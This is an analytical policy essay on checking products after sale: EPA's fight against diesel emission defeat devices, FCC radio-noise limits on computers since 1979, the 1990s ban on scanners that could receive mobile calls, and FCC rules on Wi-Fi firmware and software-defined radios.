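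Roadside sensors measure the exhaust of passing cars, which avoids the problems of refusals and careless mechanics. They can test very many vehicles without the owners knowing, which the Coordinating Research Council (2020) considers a major strength. But they mostly measure warm engines in ordinary driving, so they miss the extra pollution from a cold start.

Changes in engine design also reduced tampering. *Causes of Failure in High Emitting Cars* (1996) describes tampering as a significant problem in older cars with carburettors but a relatively minor one in cars with fuel injection. This is probably because computers in the newer cars ran the engine and the emission controls as one system, so removing a part was more likely to make the car run badly than to make it faster.

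EPA dealt with misfuelling mainly by changing the fuel. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that inspecting the roughly 100 million unleaded vehicles outside existing programmes would cost $650 million a year, before any repairs, while cutting the lead in all leaded fuel would cost about $608 million in 1986. Cutting the lead would also reduce emissions from older cars that could lawfully use leaded fuel, which inspections could not do. The limit on lead fell from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 grams in January 1986, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, leaving drivers no cheaper fuel to misuse.

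### Diesel pickups and defeat devices

Diesel pickup trucks gave owners a new reason to tamper with emission controls. Modern ones have a filter that traps soot, and many also have a catalyst that breaks down nitrogen oxides using a fluid the owner must keep refilling. According to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), some owners remove these controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, and others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck. They buy aftermarket defeat devices, which are parts or programs whose main effect is to disable emission controls. The most common is replacement engine software, which a few dozen companies wrote and sold widely, so owners needed no skill to use it.

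EPA estimated that owners had removed the controls from 557,478 of these trucks between 2009 and 2019. Investigators counted 352,109 of them from sales records for this software, assuming one truck per copy because sellers normally tied each copy to a single vehicle. Where they had figures only from distributors, they guessed that the distributors accounted for 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales and scaled up the figures, so 1,000 recorded sales at a 50% share would count as 2,000 trucks. These scaled-up figures made up the other 37% of the total.

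EPA makes clear that the estimate is not a national count. It leaves out twelve product lines for which EPA had no sales data, and all trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the hardware. Some copies may have gone unused, which would inflate the estimate. The total was about 15% of the diesel pickups of this size that left the factory with such controls. DieselNet (2022) cites other estimates of 30% to 60% for newer light diesel pickups.

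EPA expected the altered trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over their remaining lives, or about one ton each. A modern truck with working controls emits about 0.2 grams a mile, and a typical truck of the 1980s emitted about 50 times as much. With the controls removed, trucks in EPA's tests emitted 8 to 10 grams a mile, which cancels nearly all of the improvement since the 1980s.

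If 15 of every 100 modern trucks have been altered and emit 9 grams a mile, while the other 85 emit 0.2 grams, the average is about 1.5 grams, still roughly 85% below the level of the 1980s. The altered trucks produce almost nine-tenths of that pollution. The rules have achieved a great deal despite widespread tampering, but certification does not reach the owners responsible for most of the remaining pollution.

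Manufacturers can also cheat on certification. EPA found that the engine maker Cummins had installed illegal defeat devices on more than 600,000 Ram pickups, and the company agreed to repair at least 85% of them within three years. Roadside checks can detect both kinds of cheating. Spanish police used remote sensors to identify heavy trucks with high emissions and then stopped them, according to DieselNet. About 20% of trucks in one emission class exceeded the limits, and 47% of those had tampered controls, which implies tampering in roughly one truck in ten in that class.

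### Enforcement and the right to repair

EPA concentrated on the sellers, who are far fewer than the owners, and hoped that states would deal with the owners. In the few years to late 2020, it settled more than 70 civil cases involving more than a million devices. Its national initiative against the devices ran until 2023, when the work returned to the ordinary enforcement programme.

Federal policy then softened. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had gone to prison for disabling the emission controls on trucks. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with onboard diagnostics, the system that warns of failed emission controls. Civil penalties remained available, but a seller who no longer risks prison may treat a fine as a business cost.

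The owners' complaints are partly justified. Some diesel engines cut power when the exhaust fluid runs out or a sensor fails, which can strand a driver far from a dealer. In August 2025 EPA urged manufacturers to change the software so that power drops less abruptly. But EPA also notes that manufacturers more than doubled the standard horsepower and torque of diesel pickups while emissions were falling, so cleaner exhaust did not leave owners as a group with weaker trucks.

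Disputes over repair are harder to settle because software locks that prevent tampering also keep out independent mechanics and owners who only want to fix a fault. Schaeffer (2023), who heads a trade group for diesel manufacturers, whose members also earn money from repairs, attached EPA's 2020 report to testimony on a Maryland right-to-repair bill. He argued that the bill would make it easier to defeat the controls. The half-million altered trucks are weak evidence for his case, since specialist sellers had got past whatever locks those trucks had, while an ordinary mechanic could not. In February 2026 EPA issued guidance that the Clean Air Act does not stop owners of farm equipment from temporarily switching off emission controls to make a repair.

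Inspection interferes less with repair than locked software does. A tailpipe test lets owners change anything as long as the exhaust stays within the limits, and it can catch a truck however its owner altered it. But it takes about an hour of every owner's time, and the great majority have altered nothing. Regulators do not need such checks for computers' radio noise, because owners rarely have a reason to increase it. Some vehicle owners will always gain by removing exhaust controls, so someone has to inspect vehicles after the sale.

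## Limits on radio noise from computers, 1979 to 2026

Computer owners have no motive to increase radio noise, but they also have little reason to pay extra for a machine that emits less of it, because the noise affects other people, usually neighbours whose televisions or radios pick it up.

### How a computer becomes a transmitter

A digital circuit switches voltages on and off in step with a clock, a signal that repeats thousands or millions of times a second. Any signal that jumps abruptly between two levels contains many frequencies. A perfect square wave at 5 megahertz is the sum of smooth waves at 5, 15, 25, 35 megahertz and so on, which get weaker as the frequency rises. The wave at 55 megahertz has one-eleventh the strength of the one at 5. Real circuits switch less abruptly, so their highest frequencies are weaker still, but they can be strong enough to interfere with radio reception.

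The currents radiate when they reach a wire that can act as an aerial. A wire about a quarter of a wavelength long does this well. At 55 megahertz that is 1.4 metres, roughly the length of a printer cable. American television channel 2 carried its picture at 55.25 megahertz. A nearby set tuned to that channel would also pick up the computer's signal, and the difference between the two frequencies, a quarter of a megahertz, would appear as a dozen or so stripes across the screen. Two broadcasting stations made a whistle in much the same way in the 1920s. The ninth multiple, at 45 megahertz, could interfere with police or fire radios working near that frequency.

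Steven Dompier, a hobbyist, noticed that a radio near his Altair 8800, an early home computer sold from 1975, buzzed whenever the machine sorted numbers. Smith (2025) recounts in *Waves Of Interference* that Dompier then worked out how to use the interference to play a Beatles song.

In a guide for manufacturers, the FCC (1993) explains how to limit the noise by designing circuits that produce less of it, enclosing them in a well-grounded case, and filtering the power supply so that the noise does not escape along the electrical wiring.

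### The rule of 1979

Computers caused only a small share of the complaints that reached the FCC in the 1970s. Smith quotes an Associated Press report from December 1977 that attributed 83% of complaints about television interference to CB radio, leaving at most 17% for all other sources. *A Selective History of Part 15 of the FCC Rules*, published by In Compliance Magazine, reports, however, that a growing number of complaints about computers led the FCC to begin talks with IBM and other large manufacturers, and that the agency opened a formal proceeding in 1976.

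Both motives appear to have mattered, but the FCC acted mainly on a forecast. In its September 1979 order, it warned of "an intolerable interference problem similar to CB interference problems" unless it moved quickly. Its main aim was to protect people from interference caused by a neighbour's computer, and it was less concerned about interference between devices in the same home.

Until 1968, the FCC could forbid people to operate equipment that caused interference, but it could not require manufacturers to meet a standard before selling it. Congress gave it that power in 1968, and the 1979 rules used it to move the burden from users to manufacturers, as the federal appeals court in Boston described in *Computer Systems of America, Inc. v. Data General Corporation* (1990). Restraints on users had failed badly with CB radio, which had millions of users.

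As an alternative to limiting emissions, the FCC asked in 1978 whether manufacturers should make televisions and similar equipment more resistant to interference. It noted that this would raise production costs and that the public might still choose the cheaper sets. In 1982 Congress authorized the FCC to set such standards, but the agency mostly relied on voluntary ones.

The FCC divided computers into Class A, for offices and factories, and Class B, for use anywhere, including homes. Class B computers had to meet stricter limits because they were likely to be closer to televisions and radios. The class depends on how a company markets a computer, so the FCC treats any model sold through shops or mail order and advertised to the general public as Class B.

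By 1993 the maker of a home computer had to test the design, send the FCC a report with design drawings, and pay an $845 application fee. A new applicant also paid $45 for an identifying code. Nobody could sell the machine until the FCC approved it, and the agency processed 90% of applications within 35 days. Each machine then carried a permanent label with its identification number. The maker of an office computer did the same tests but only had to keep the report on file.

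Manufacturers must also print a notice in the manual. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information to the user* (2021) requires makers of office equipment to state that the limits provide "reasonable protection", which is less than a guarantee.

The FCC exempts many digital devices from the limits, including those used only in vehicles, household appliances such as washing machines, and specialised medical equipment. Their owners must still stop any harmful interference they cause.

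A person may build up to five devices for personal use without equipment authorisation, provided they are not marketed or built from a kit. Because home builders may have no means of measuring the noise, the FCC expects them only to follow good engineering practice and meet the limits as far as they can. The exemption adds little interference, since few people build computers from scratch, and it leaves hobbyists free to experiment. Anyone who wants to sell even a small batch must meet the same standards as a large manufacturer such as IBM.

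### The limits and a worked example

The present limits cover the noise a device radiates through the air and the noise it sends down the power line. For radiated noise, *Radiated emission limits*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets limits for home devices at a distance of 3 metres and for office devices at 10 metres. Field strength is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so multiplying a home limit by 3/10 gives a figure that can be compared with the office limit.

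| Frequency (megahertz) | Home limit at 3 metres | Home limit converted to 10 metres | Office limit at 10 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 88 | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| 88 to 216 | 150 | 45 | 150 |
| 216 to 960 | 200 | 60 | 210 |
| Above 960 | 500 | 150 | 300 |

The limits are in microvolts per metre, which engineers usually convert to decibels by multiplying the logarithm of the figure by 20. The home limit of 100 at 3 metres becomes 40 decibels, or 29.5 when converted to 10 metres. The office limit of 90 at 10 metres becomes 39.1. Office equipment may therefore exceed the home limit by nearly 10 decibels, which is three times the field strength or nine times the power. The conversion by distance is only approximate at low frequencies. At 30 megahertz the wave is 10 metres long, so an instrument 3 metres from the computer is less than a third of a wavelength away, where the field does not yet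 fall off so regularly.

Suppose a laboratory measures 160 microvolts per metre at 55 megahertz, 3 metres from a new computer. This exceeds the home limit of 100. At 10 metres the field would be about 48, well below the office limit of 90, so the manufacturer could lawfully sell the computer to businesses as it is. To sell it for home use, the company would have to cut the noise at that frequency by more than a third.

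A computer that only just meets the home limit can still cause interference. The FCC designed the limit to protect a receiver about 10 metres away, as in the house or flat next door, where the computer's noise would be about 30 microvolts per metre. For the lowest channels, the agency set the edge of a television station's service area at about 224 microvolts per metre. A viewer there would receive the station only about seven times as strongly as the neighbour's computer, and an analogue picture could show stripes even at much higher ratios.

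Radio amateurs are worse off, because they listen for signals far weaker than broadcasts. *FCC rules and regulations*, from ARRL, the American national association of radio amateurs, points out that the FCC set the limits to protect a neighbour's television from interference by a video game. These limits do not always protect amateur reception.

### What happened to interference

Nobody seems to have measured interference from computers in the same way before and after 1979, so the best evidence is the FCC's own judgement. Its *Revision of Part 15 of the rules* (1987) reported that office equipment had "not been a major source of harmful interference" since the agency adopted its limits. It attributed this partly to the small number of such machines and their distance from homes, so it did not credit the limits alone.

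The same document proposed making the home limits between 30 and 960 megahertz the general standard for many kinds of devices. That suggests the FCC's engineers were satisfied with how the limits had worked in homes. But they were assessing their own rule, and they published no count of complaints to support their view.

A low number of complaints would not show that interference is rare, either. *Nonlicensed Devices*, from NTIA, the agency that manages the federal government's radio frequencies, found few reports of interference from unlicensed devices but warned that many cases go unreported. A viewer who sees stripes on a screen may blame the television, the weather or the station, and has no easy way to trace them to a computer next door.

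Other changes would have reduced the harm even without the limits. Cable reached about a fifth of American homes with television in 1980 and well over half by 1990, and a shielded cable picks up much less noise than a rooftop aerial. In 2009 full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting, and most of them left the lowest channels. But the number of computers grew enormously, and their clocks became hundreds of times faster, which spread the noise over higher frequencies. Without limits, there would almost certainly have been far more noise, but it is much less clear how many people would have noticed it.

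Comparing complaint rates in the United States and Europe might help, but nobody appears to have done so. Many European countries did not make such limits compulsory for computers until the 1990s, though European households lived closer together than American ones and also watched television through aerials.

The First Circuit case involved four large Data General computers that nobody had to test. Under the phase-in, the FCC exempted office models already in production before October 1981, as long as the manufacturer built the machines before October 1983 and labelled them as untested. A leasing company that had bought the four machines argued that they were unlawful and so could not be sold. The court disagreed, because exempt machines broke the rules only if they caused interference, and the leasing company conceded that it had no evidence of any. Four machines are weak evidence, but the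 FCC wrote in 1984 that risking some interference from exempt equipment and correcting it case by case might be more cost-effective.

### Checks after approval

In 1996 the FCC stopped requiring its own approval for home computers. Its *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedures for Digital Devices* (1996) let manufacturers test a machine at an accredited laboratory and declare that it complied. Anyone who assembled a computer from already authorised parts no longer had to test the finished machine, which especially helped small local assemblers.

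The FCC could still check compliance by asking a company for its test data, due within 14 days, or for a sample machine, normally due within 60. A company that chooses its own sample can choose a quiet one, so requesting a sample is a weaker check than buying machines from shops.

When the FCC proposed the change in 1995, ARRL, the American radio amateurs' association, warned that more untested devices would reach the market. Its greatest fear was that the FCC would neither enforce the rules nor find out how many manufacturers were complying. The FCC does not seem to have regularly published the failure rate from its checks, so it is impossible to tell what share of computers on sale exceed the limits.

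Most enforcement begins with a complaint. The FCC has fined both manufacturers and operators of unlicensed devices, according to ARRL's *FCC Enforcement Activities and Consumer Devices*. It also writes letters, including one about a licensed amateur in Chelmsford, Massachusetts, who had complained of interference that appeared to come from consumer equipment. The FCC explained in the letter that it must ensure such problems are fixed within a reasonable time. These fines and letters are evidence of violations, but they can't be used to estimate how common violations are because they depend largely on who complains.

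Private bodies began to certify devices on the FCC's behalf in 2000 and had taken over all certification testing by 2015. Makers can now usually declare for themselves that a device without a transmitter complies with the rules, but most devices with a wireless transmitter need certification, according to National Law Review's *FCC Authorization of Digital Devices*. A laptop with Wi-Fi needs certification for its transmitter, though its maker may declare that the rest of the machine complies.

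### What the limits cost computer makers

Manufacturers of home computers had little time to adapt. *Kilobaud*, a hobbyist magazine that Smith quotes, told them in 1981 that the FCC had given them until January of that year to solve the problem or "close up shop". The magazine also complained that the agency treated a computer with 8 kilobytes of memory, expandable to 16, as two different computers, so small companies that offered upgrades had to do more testing.

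Atari responded by shielding the Atari 800 so heavily that metal covered even the cartridge slots. Apple, which had known about the problem since 1976 according to the FCC's order, reduced the noise in later versions of the Apple II. It had originally sold that computer without the part that connected it to a television's aerial socket. That part would have needed FCC approval, and another company sold it separately. Smith also attributes the recall of the Apple III to poor shielding, but most histories blame overheating and other hardware faults.

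The FCC expected its 1996 change to save industry about $250 million a year in administrative expenses. Americans bought roughly 25 million personal computers that year, so the saving would be about $10 a machine, or less if the estimate included separately sold printers, monitors and other peripherals. The FCC wanted to justify its reform, and its forecast did not include the cost of shielding, which manufacturers still had to pay.

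For a company that made only 50 units of a model, the application fee alone added about $17 to the price of each computer, and laboratory tests could cost much more. The FCC acknowledged in 1996 that its old procedure had particularly burdened small manufacturers. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies gave up because of it.

### Werbach's argument that regulation helped

Werbach rejects the common belief that the computer industry thrived because the government left it alone. His best evidence concerns the telephone network. In the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the FCC stopped AT&T, then the national telephone monopoly, from forbidding customers to connect other companies' equipment to its lines. The agency later set technical standards that let anyone sell a compatible device, so independent companies could sell modems, which connected home computers to each other by telephone.

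The FCC also kept AT&T from using its monopoly to dominate computer services. From 1980 the company could offer services such as data processing only through a separate subsidiary, which had to buy telephone capacity on the same terms as its competitors. Werbach's other good example is the decision to open some radio frequencies to unlicensed devices, which led to Wi-Fi.

In each of these cases the FCC restrained a powerful company or opened something that had been closed. The noise limits did neither, and Werbach offers no evidence that they helped anyone sell computers. He also concedes that much of the government's involvement in wireless has restricted hardware innovation.

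A better argument for the noise limits is that they solved a problem no single company could solve. A manufacturer that added shielding would have lost sales to cheaper, noisier rivals, because the shielding protected its customers' neighbours, who weren't buying the computer. Limits that applied to every manufacturer removed that disadvantage. They may also have spared the industry the backlash that CB radio suffered, though home computers might never have become as unpopular with neighbours as CB sets were.

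Smith goes further and suggests that the limits taught engineers to build computers that emit little radio noise, which made laptops and Wi-Fi possible. He thinks Toshiba may have done well in early laptops because it had to meet strict Japanese standards too. The argument is plausible but weak, because the Japanese scheme was voluntary and run by the industry's own council. Companies that put Wi-Fi receivers inside laptops also had their own reason to reduce radio noise, since noise from the processor would drown out the signal.

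The computer industry grew after 1981, so the limits did not cripple it, but demand was rising so fast that companies could probably have coped with even a fairly bad rule.

### Approval for other purposes

Once every device of a given type needs official approval, a government can attach conditions unrelated to radio noise. In 1996 Congress required new television sets with screens of 13 inches or more to contain a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their ratings for violence and sexual content. The FCC applied the requirement from January 2000 and included computers that could receive broadcast television.

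Unlike most built-in blocks, the V-chip works only if the owner turns it on. This removes nearly all of the burden on lawful users, but it also makes the block easy to ignore. In a 2004 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, only 15% of parents had ever used a V-chip, and many did not know their television contained one.

The FCC tried something similar without an instruction from Congress when it adopted the broadcast flag, an anti-copying rule that a court threw out in 2005. The flag was a marker in a digital television signal, and from July 2005 receivers would have had to detect it and limit copying of the programme. In *American Library Association v. FCC*, the agency relied on its general authority over communications. It could not use the 1968 law on interference, because copying a programme does not disturb anybody's reception.

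The case also showed how the flag could block lawful use. Librarians at North Carolina State University helped lecturers share short broadcast clips with distance-learning students, and the court accepted that the flag would probably prevent this. Congress never gave the FCC the authority it lacked, and the agency deleted the rule in 2011.

Congress gave the FCC authority to refuse approval on security grounds. A law signed in March 2020 required it to list communications equipment that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. The first list, published a year later, covered equipment from five Chinese companies, Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. At first the list only stopped companies from buying the equipment with federal subsidies. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 ordered the FCC to stop authorising equipment on the list, and the FCC adopted rules to do so in November 2022.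 The rules also barred the listed companies from declaring their own compliance, so even their devices without transmitters needed certification.

The ban on cameras and two-way radios from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera depended on the buyer's purpose. The companies could not sell them for guarding government buildings or critical infrastructure, but a shop could still buy a camera to watch its till. Because the devices needed FCC approval before they could be sold, the FCC refused to approve them until each company had a plan to prevent sales for the banned purposes. In April 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the rules but found that the FCC had defined critical infrastructure too broadly.

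In October 2025 the FCC extended the bans to devices that contain listed components, and gave itself a procedure for stopping further sales of models it had already approved. It added foreign-made drones to the list in December 2025 and foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026. Both additions applied to new models, and people could keep using the ones they owned.

The FCC can still reject a router that meets every technical limit, on national security grounds, because of where its manufacturer built it. A laboratory cannot measure national security the way it measures radio noise, and engineers cannot fix the problem by adding shielding. Companies are therefore less certain what the FCC will approve, and buyers have fewer products to choose from.

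The security benefit is also uncertain, because the bans do not cover equipment people already own. In a court-approved operation around the end of 2023, the FBI disrupted Chinese state hackers who had taken over hundreds of American routers, mostly Cisco and Netgear models that the manufacturers no longer updated. A ban on new foreign routers would have left those in place. It might prevent a manufacturer from hiding a weakness in future models, but requiring manufacturers to keep issuing security updates would have more directly addressed the weakness the hackers used.

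## Scanners, Wi-Fi firmware and jammers, 1986 to 2026

The noise limits on computers cover radio energy that a device emits by accident. Regulators have also tried to limit what people do on purpose with tunable radios, which can work on many frequencies, most of them lawful for one use or another. In the United States, they began with receivers and then turned to software-controlled transmitters. They also banned jammers, which transmit only to drown out other signals.

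### Listening to mobile calls

Early mobile phones sent speech as an unencrypted analogue signal, and any receiver tuned to the right frequency could turn it back into sound. Hobbyists already owned scanners, radios that switch automatically among many frequencies and stop when they find a signal. Most used them to listen to police and fire crews, but many models also covered the cellular frequencies.

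Congress first targeted listeners, making it a crime under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 to intercept a mobile call. A first offender who listened to an unscrambled call for no unlawful or financial purpose risked only a $500 fine. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), a report on the bill, explains that senators changed the test from "willful" to "intentional" interception to reassure hobbyists who might tune past a call by chance. Hobbyists also argued that merely listening should be lawful. The committee replied that wiretap law already covered calls that travelled partly by wire, and that following a particular call took some effort because the system passed it from one mast to the next.

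The police could hardly enforce this law, because a listener, unlike a broadcaster, transmits nothing an inspector could trace. Thompson (1997), in *Cell phone snooping*, found very few prosecutions, although many enthusiasts openly admitted to listening. Prosecutors also had to prove intent, and many people thought that anyone talking over the radio could not expect privacy. The weak enforcement did not greatly trouble Thompson, partly because victims could sue, but few victims would ever learn that somebody had been listening.

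In 1992 Congress regulated the scanners themselves, through a clause in the *Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1992), a law mostly about premium-rate phone numbers. Under the U.S. Code, the FCC had to refuse equipment authorisation to any scanner that could receive the cellular frequencies, could readily be altered by the user to do so, or could be fitted with a decoder for digital calls. Manufacturers and importers had until 26 April 1994 to stop supplying such scanners. Before the law, more than 22 brands of scanner could pick up mobile calls, according to the House Commerce Committee's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999).

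This built-in block was unusually simple. The scanner skipped a range of frequencies without having to analyze the signals, and its owner lost very little lawful use.

The block applied only to new scanners, so dealers could sell their remaining stock and owners could keep what they had. The Los Angeles Times' *Snoop City* (1996) describes shops buying up all the old models they could find. After one retailer in Glendale, California, advertised that manufacturers could no longer make them, the scanners "started selling like crazy".

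Bob Grove, who published a magazine for scanner users, estimated for the same article that 10 to 15 million Americans owned scanners and that fewer than 10% of them listened to mobile calls. By his figures, there could still have been almost 1.5 million eavesdroppers. The estimate is rough, and Grove had an interest in making the hobby look harmless because he also sold and modified scanners.

Grove thought it was impossible to stop people from modifying the new models. A demonstration before a House subcommittee in February 1997 supported this view, and the House Commerce Committee's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1998* (1998) records how easily someone could alter a shop-bought scanner.

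### The Gingrich call

The hearing followed an interception that embarrassed Congress. On 21 December 1996 Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, discussed an ethics case against him in a conference call with other Republican leaders. One of them, John Boehner, was speaking from a car phone in Florida. John and Alice Martin heard the call on a police scanner, recognised some of the voices and recorded it. They gave the tape to Jim McDermott, the senior Democrat on the House Ethics Committee, who played it to reporters.

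John Martin had bought the scanner at a Radio Shack that September, more than two years after the ban on making such scanners took effect, and had allegedly not modified it. The scanner may have been old stock, or its block may have worked badly. A receiver can pick up a strong signal on a frequency other than the one its owner selected, so a gap in the tuning range does not always keep calls out.

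The Martins pleaded guilty, and the court fined them $500 each. In *Boehner v. McDermott* (2007), the D.C. Circuit upheld an award to Boehner of $60,000 in damages, plus legal fees, because McDermott had passed the tape on. The vote was five to four, and the majority relied on the duty of confidentiality McDermott had accepted when he joined the Ethics Committee. One judge in the majority wrote that the First Amendment would otherwise have protected the disclosure. In 2001 the Supreme Court had protected a radio host who broadcast a mobile call that someone else had illegally recorded. The rule against sharing recordings therefore limited speech more than the gap in the scanners' frequency coverage did.

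The Martins were casual listeners, and they caused the best-known breach of the period because they happened to recognise a voice. Their case also complicates an argument in *Much ado about wireless telephone privacy*, a commentary in the trade magazine Urgent Communications. The commentary accepts that limits on receivers may discourage casual listeners, but argues that these people seldom know whose call they have heard and soon grow bored, while thieves and industrial spies carry on with equipment the rules don't reach. This is probably right about most calls.

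Lawmakers at the 1997 hearing wanted tougher limits on scanners but also criticised the phone industry for doing too little to protect its customers, as Gregson (1997) reported in *Congress Finds Everyone Has Their Own Ideas on Eavesdropping*. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the subcommittee, introduced a bill to widen the ban. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1997) warned that the bill would make it a crime to listen to any signal meant for somebody else, and could end the use of police scanners in newsrooms. The House passed versions of the bill in 1998 and 1999, but neither became law.

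The FCC tightened its scanner rules in March 1999. *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) required new scanners to weaken cellular signals by at least 38 decibels, a factor of about 6,300 in power, whatever frequency they were tuned to. Manufacturers had to put the tuning circuits out of reach and design them so that tampering would probably break the scanner. They also had to attach a permanent warning label, 13 years after the Senate committee had suggested one.

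The FCC's scanner restrictions made tinkering harder. The agency began to treat anyone who altered even one scanner to receive mobile calls as its manufacturer, however old the scanner was, and the exemption for home-built devices did not cover such changes. It also stopped publishing circuit diagrams from scanner makers' applications, which anyone had been able to inspect once a model was approved. ARRL's *FCC Issues Strengthened Scanner Receiver Rules* (1999) reported that the rules exempted the amateur radio service but would still affect new amateur sets that scanned other frequencies.

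### The ban and the new phones

While the FCC was tightening its rules, phone companies were replacing their analogue networks with digital ones. A digital phone turns speech into a stream of data, which an ordinary scanner plays as noise. The House Commerce Committee estimated that equipment for intercepting analogue calls cost about $200, and equipment for intercepting digital calls $10,000 to $30,000. Many digital networks also encrypted calls, though often weakly.

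Each year the FCC reported the share of customers with digital phones. Multiplying the analogue share by the total number of customers gives the number whose calls an ordinary scanner could still pick up.

| End of year | Digital share | Mobile customers (millions) | Analogue customers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 30% | 69 | 48 |
| 1999 | 51% | 86 | 42 |
| 2000 | 62% | 110 | 42 |
| 2001 | 80% | 128 | 26 |
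| 2002 | 88% | 142 | 17 |

The analogue share fell by almost half between 1998 and 2000, but the number of analogue customers fell by only about an eighth because so many people were buying phones. After 2000, that number dropped quickly. These figures slightly understate the risk, since many digital phones switched to analogue where there was no digital signal. Phone companies' duty to provide analogue service ended on 18 February 2008, according to the FCC's *Analog-to-Digital Transition for Wireless Telephone Service*.

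The ban alone would have protected callers much more slowly than the switch to digital phones did. If a scanner lasts 15 years, some of those made just before April 1994 would still have worked in 2009, and easily altered models made just before October 1999 would have worked until 2014. By 2002 only 12% of customers still had analogue phones, and the digital phones that replaced them protected callers from every scanner, including old and modified ones.

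The new phones therefore account for most of the fall in eavesdropping, although nobody counted eavesdroppers before or after either change. The ban probably kept some casual users from buying a scanner that picked up calls during the 1990s. It may also have delayed a market in cheap digital decoders, as the House committee hoped. Software-controlled receivers costing a few tens of dollars became common in the 2010s, and many could tune to mobile frequencies, but ordinary owners still could not hear calls because the phones encrypted them.

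Phone companies switched to digital systems mainly to fit more calls into the same frequencies and to reduce fraud, rather than to protect privacy. Digital systems made it harder to steal the identification codes that phones transmitted, which thieves used to make free calls. An executive at the phone company AirTouch told the Los Angeles Times that the industry did not guarantee callers' privacy.

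Pell and Soghoian (2014), in *Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore*, criticise Congress for outlawing new scanners instead of looking for ways to secure the networks. They note that the ban did nothing about the millions of scanners already in use. They also warn that the problem is returning, because equipment that exploits weaknesses in digital networks is becoming cheaper and spreading beyond governments. On their account, a redesigned network can also become insecure over time and needs continued repair.

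Congress has never removed the scanner clause, which was still in the U.S. Code section *Devices which interfere with radio reception* in March 2026. Crawford (2020), who writes a newsletter on the history of technology, traces the rule to the now-closed analogue phone service. Keeping the clause does little harm because the frequencies now carry encrypted traffic, but manufacturers still have to design scanners to guard against a danger that has nearly gone.

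### Transmitters that run on software

The scanner rules assumed that a radio's hardware fixed what it could do. In a software-defined radio, software sets the frequency, power and type of signal, so an update can change how the radio transmits after a laboratory has tested and approved it.

The FCC adopted its first rules for software-defined radios in 2001. A manufacturer that certified a product as one could get later software changes approved more easily, but had to ensure that the radio would accept only approved software. Few companies sought this certification. In 2005 the FCC made it compulsory for radios that their makers designed, or expected, to be reprogrammed by others. This gave companies a reason to keep outsiders away from the software, since doing so avoided the requirement. In 2007 the FCC added that a maker whose security relied entirely on open-source software, which anyone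 can read and change, would have a hard time proving that its radio was secure.

Some companies were already more restrictive than the rules required. Volunteers in Urbana, Illinois, were writing software to build cheap neighbourhood networks from ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, and needed to know how to control the chips. Broadcom and Atheros, which made the most advanced chips, refused to tell them. The companies said publishing this information would be illegal because users could then raise a chip's power or change its frequency.

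Christian Sandvig, David Young and Sascha Meinrath examined this refusal in a 2004 paper, *Hidden Interfaces to "Ownerless" Networks*. Werbach cites the refusal as a case of chip makers withholding documentation because of FCC rules that did not require them to. The closest rule bars user controls that would let a device break the limits. A technical manual for programmers is hardly such a control, though a cautious lawyer might have worried about it. The software-radio rules were still voluntary at the time.

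Other companies' conduct supports the paper's conclusion. OpenBSD, a volunteer project that writes a free operating system, complained in a 2007 slide that American Wi-Fi chip makers all refused to release documentation, while Taiwanese, Chinese and European makers released theirs. Equipment containing the foreign chips also had to meet FCC limits to be sold in the United States. In 2008 Atheros itself published the code it had been withholding, and in 2010 Broadcom released an open driver, although the FCC had not relaxed its rules. The companies probably also had commercial reasons for secrecy, such as hiding their designs from competitors.

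The secrecy did little to stop skilled users. According to the OpenBSD slide, 20% of Wi-Fi hardware was documented, but the volunteers had got most of the rest working by studying how it behaved. The secrecy did delay people who only wanted to build a lawful network.

### Weather radar and the rules of 2014

Interference with weather radar gave the FCC a better reason to worry. About 45 large American airports have a radar that detects wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can bring down an aircraft as it lands or takes off. These radars work between 5.60 and 5.65 gigahertz. In 2003 the FCC opened the surrounding frequencies to Wi-Fi and similar equipment under a licence by rule. Devices using these frequencies must listen for radar and change channel when they detect it.

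In 2009 the radar at San Juan, Puerto Rico, began to show false echoes, and other airports reported the same problem. Investigators traced much of the interference to small internet companies that had put transmitters on towers and tall buildings. Some had changed the software settings so that equipment approved for other frequencies transmitted in the radar band without checking for radar signals. Most home routers posed much less risk because they were indoors and close to the ground.

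The operators were as easy to find as the stray broadcasters of 1927, and the FCC fined them, but the problem kept recurring. In 2020 the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each for three more internet companies in Puerto Rico.

In 2014 the FCC also required manufacturers to build security features into all Wi-Fi equipment using the 5-gigahertz bands, to stop other people reprogramming it to work outside its approved limits. The rule applied to new approvals from June 2015 and to everything on sale from June 2016.

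The rule covered only the radio's limits, but in its March 2015 guidance the FCC also asked manufacturers to explain how they prevented owners from installing third-party firmware, and gave one popular free program as an example. Many owners install such firmware for lawful reasons, such as adding features or improving network security. It can also keep an old router safe after its maker stops issuing updates.

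Developers and security researchers objected to the guidance and to a related proposal that the FCC published that summer. A group of about 260 people, including Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, suggested instead that manufacturers publish the code for their radios, so that anyone could check compliance, and commit to fixing security faults. In November 2015 the FCC removed the question about third-party firmware and said that it wanted to protect only the radio settings.

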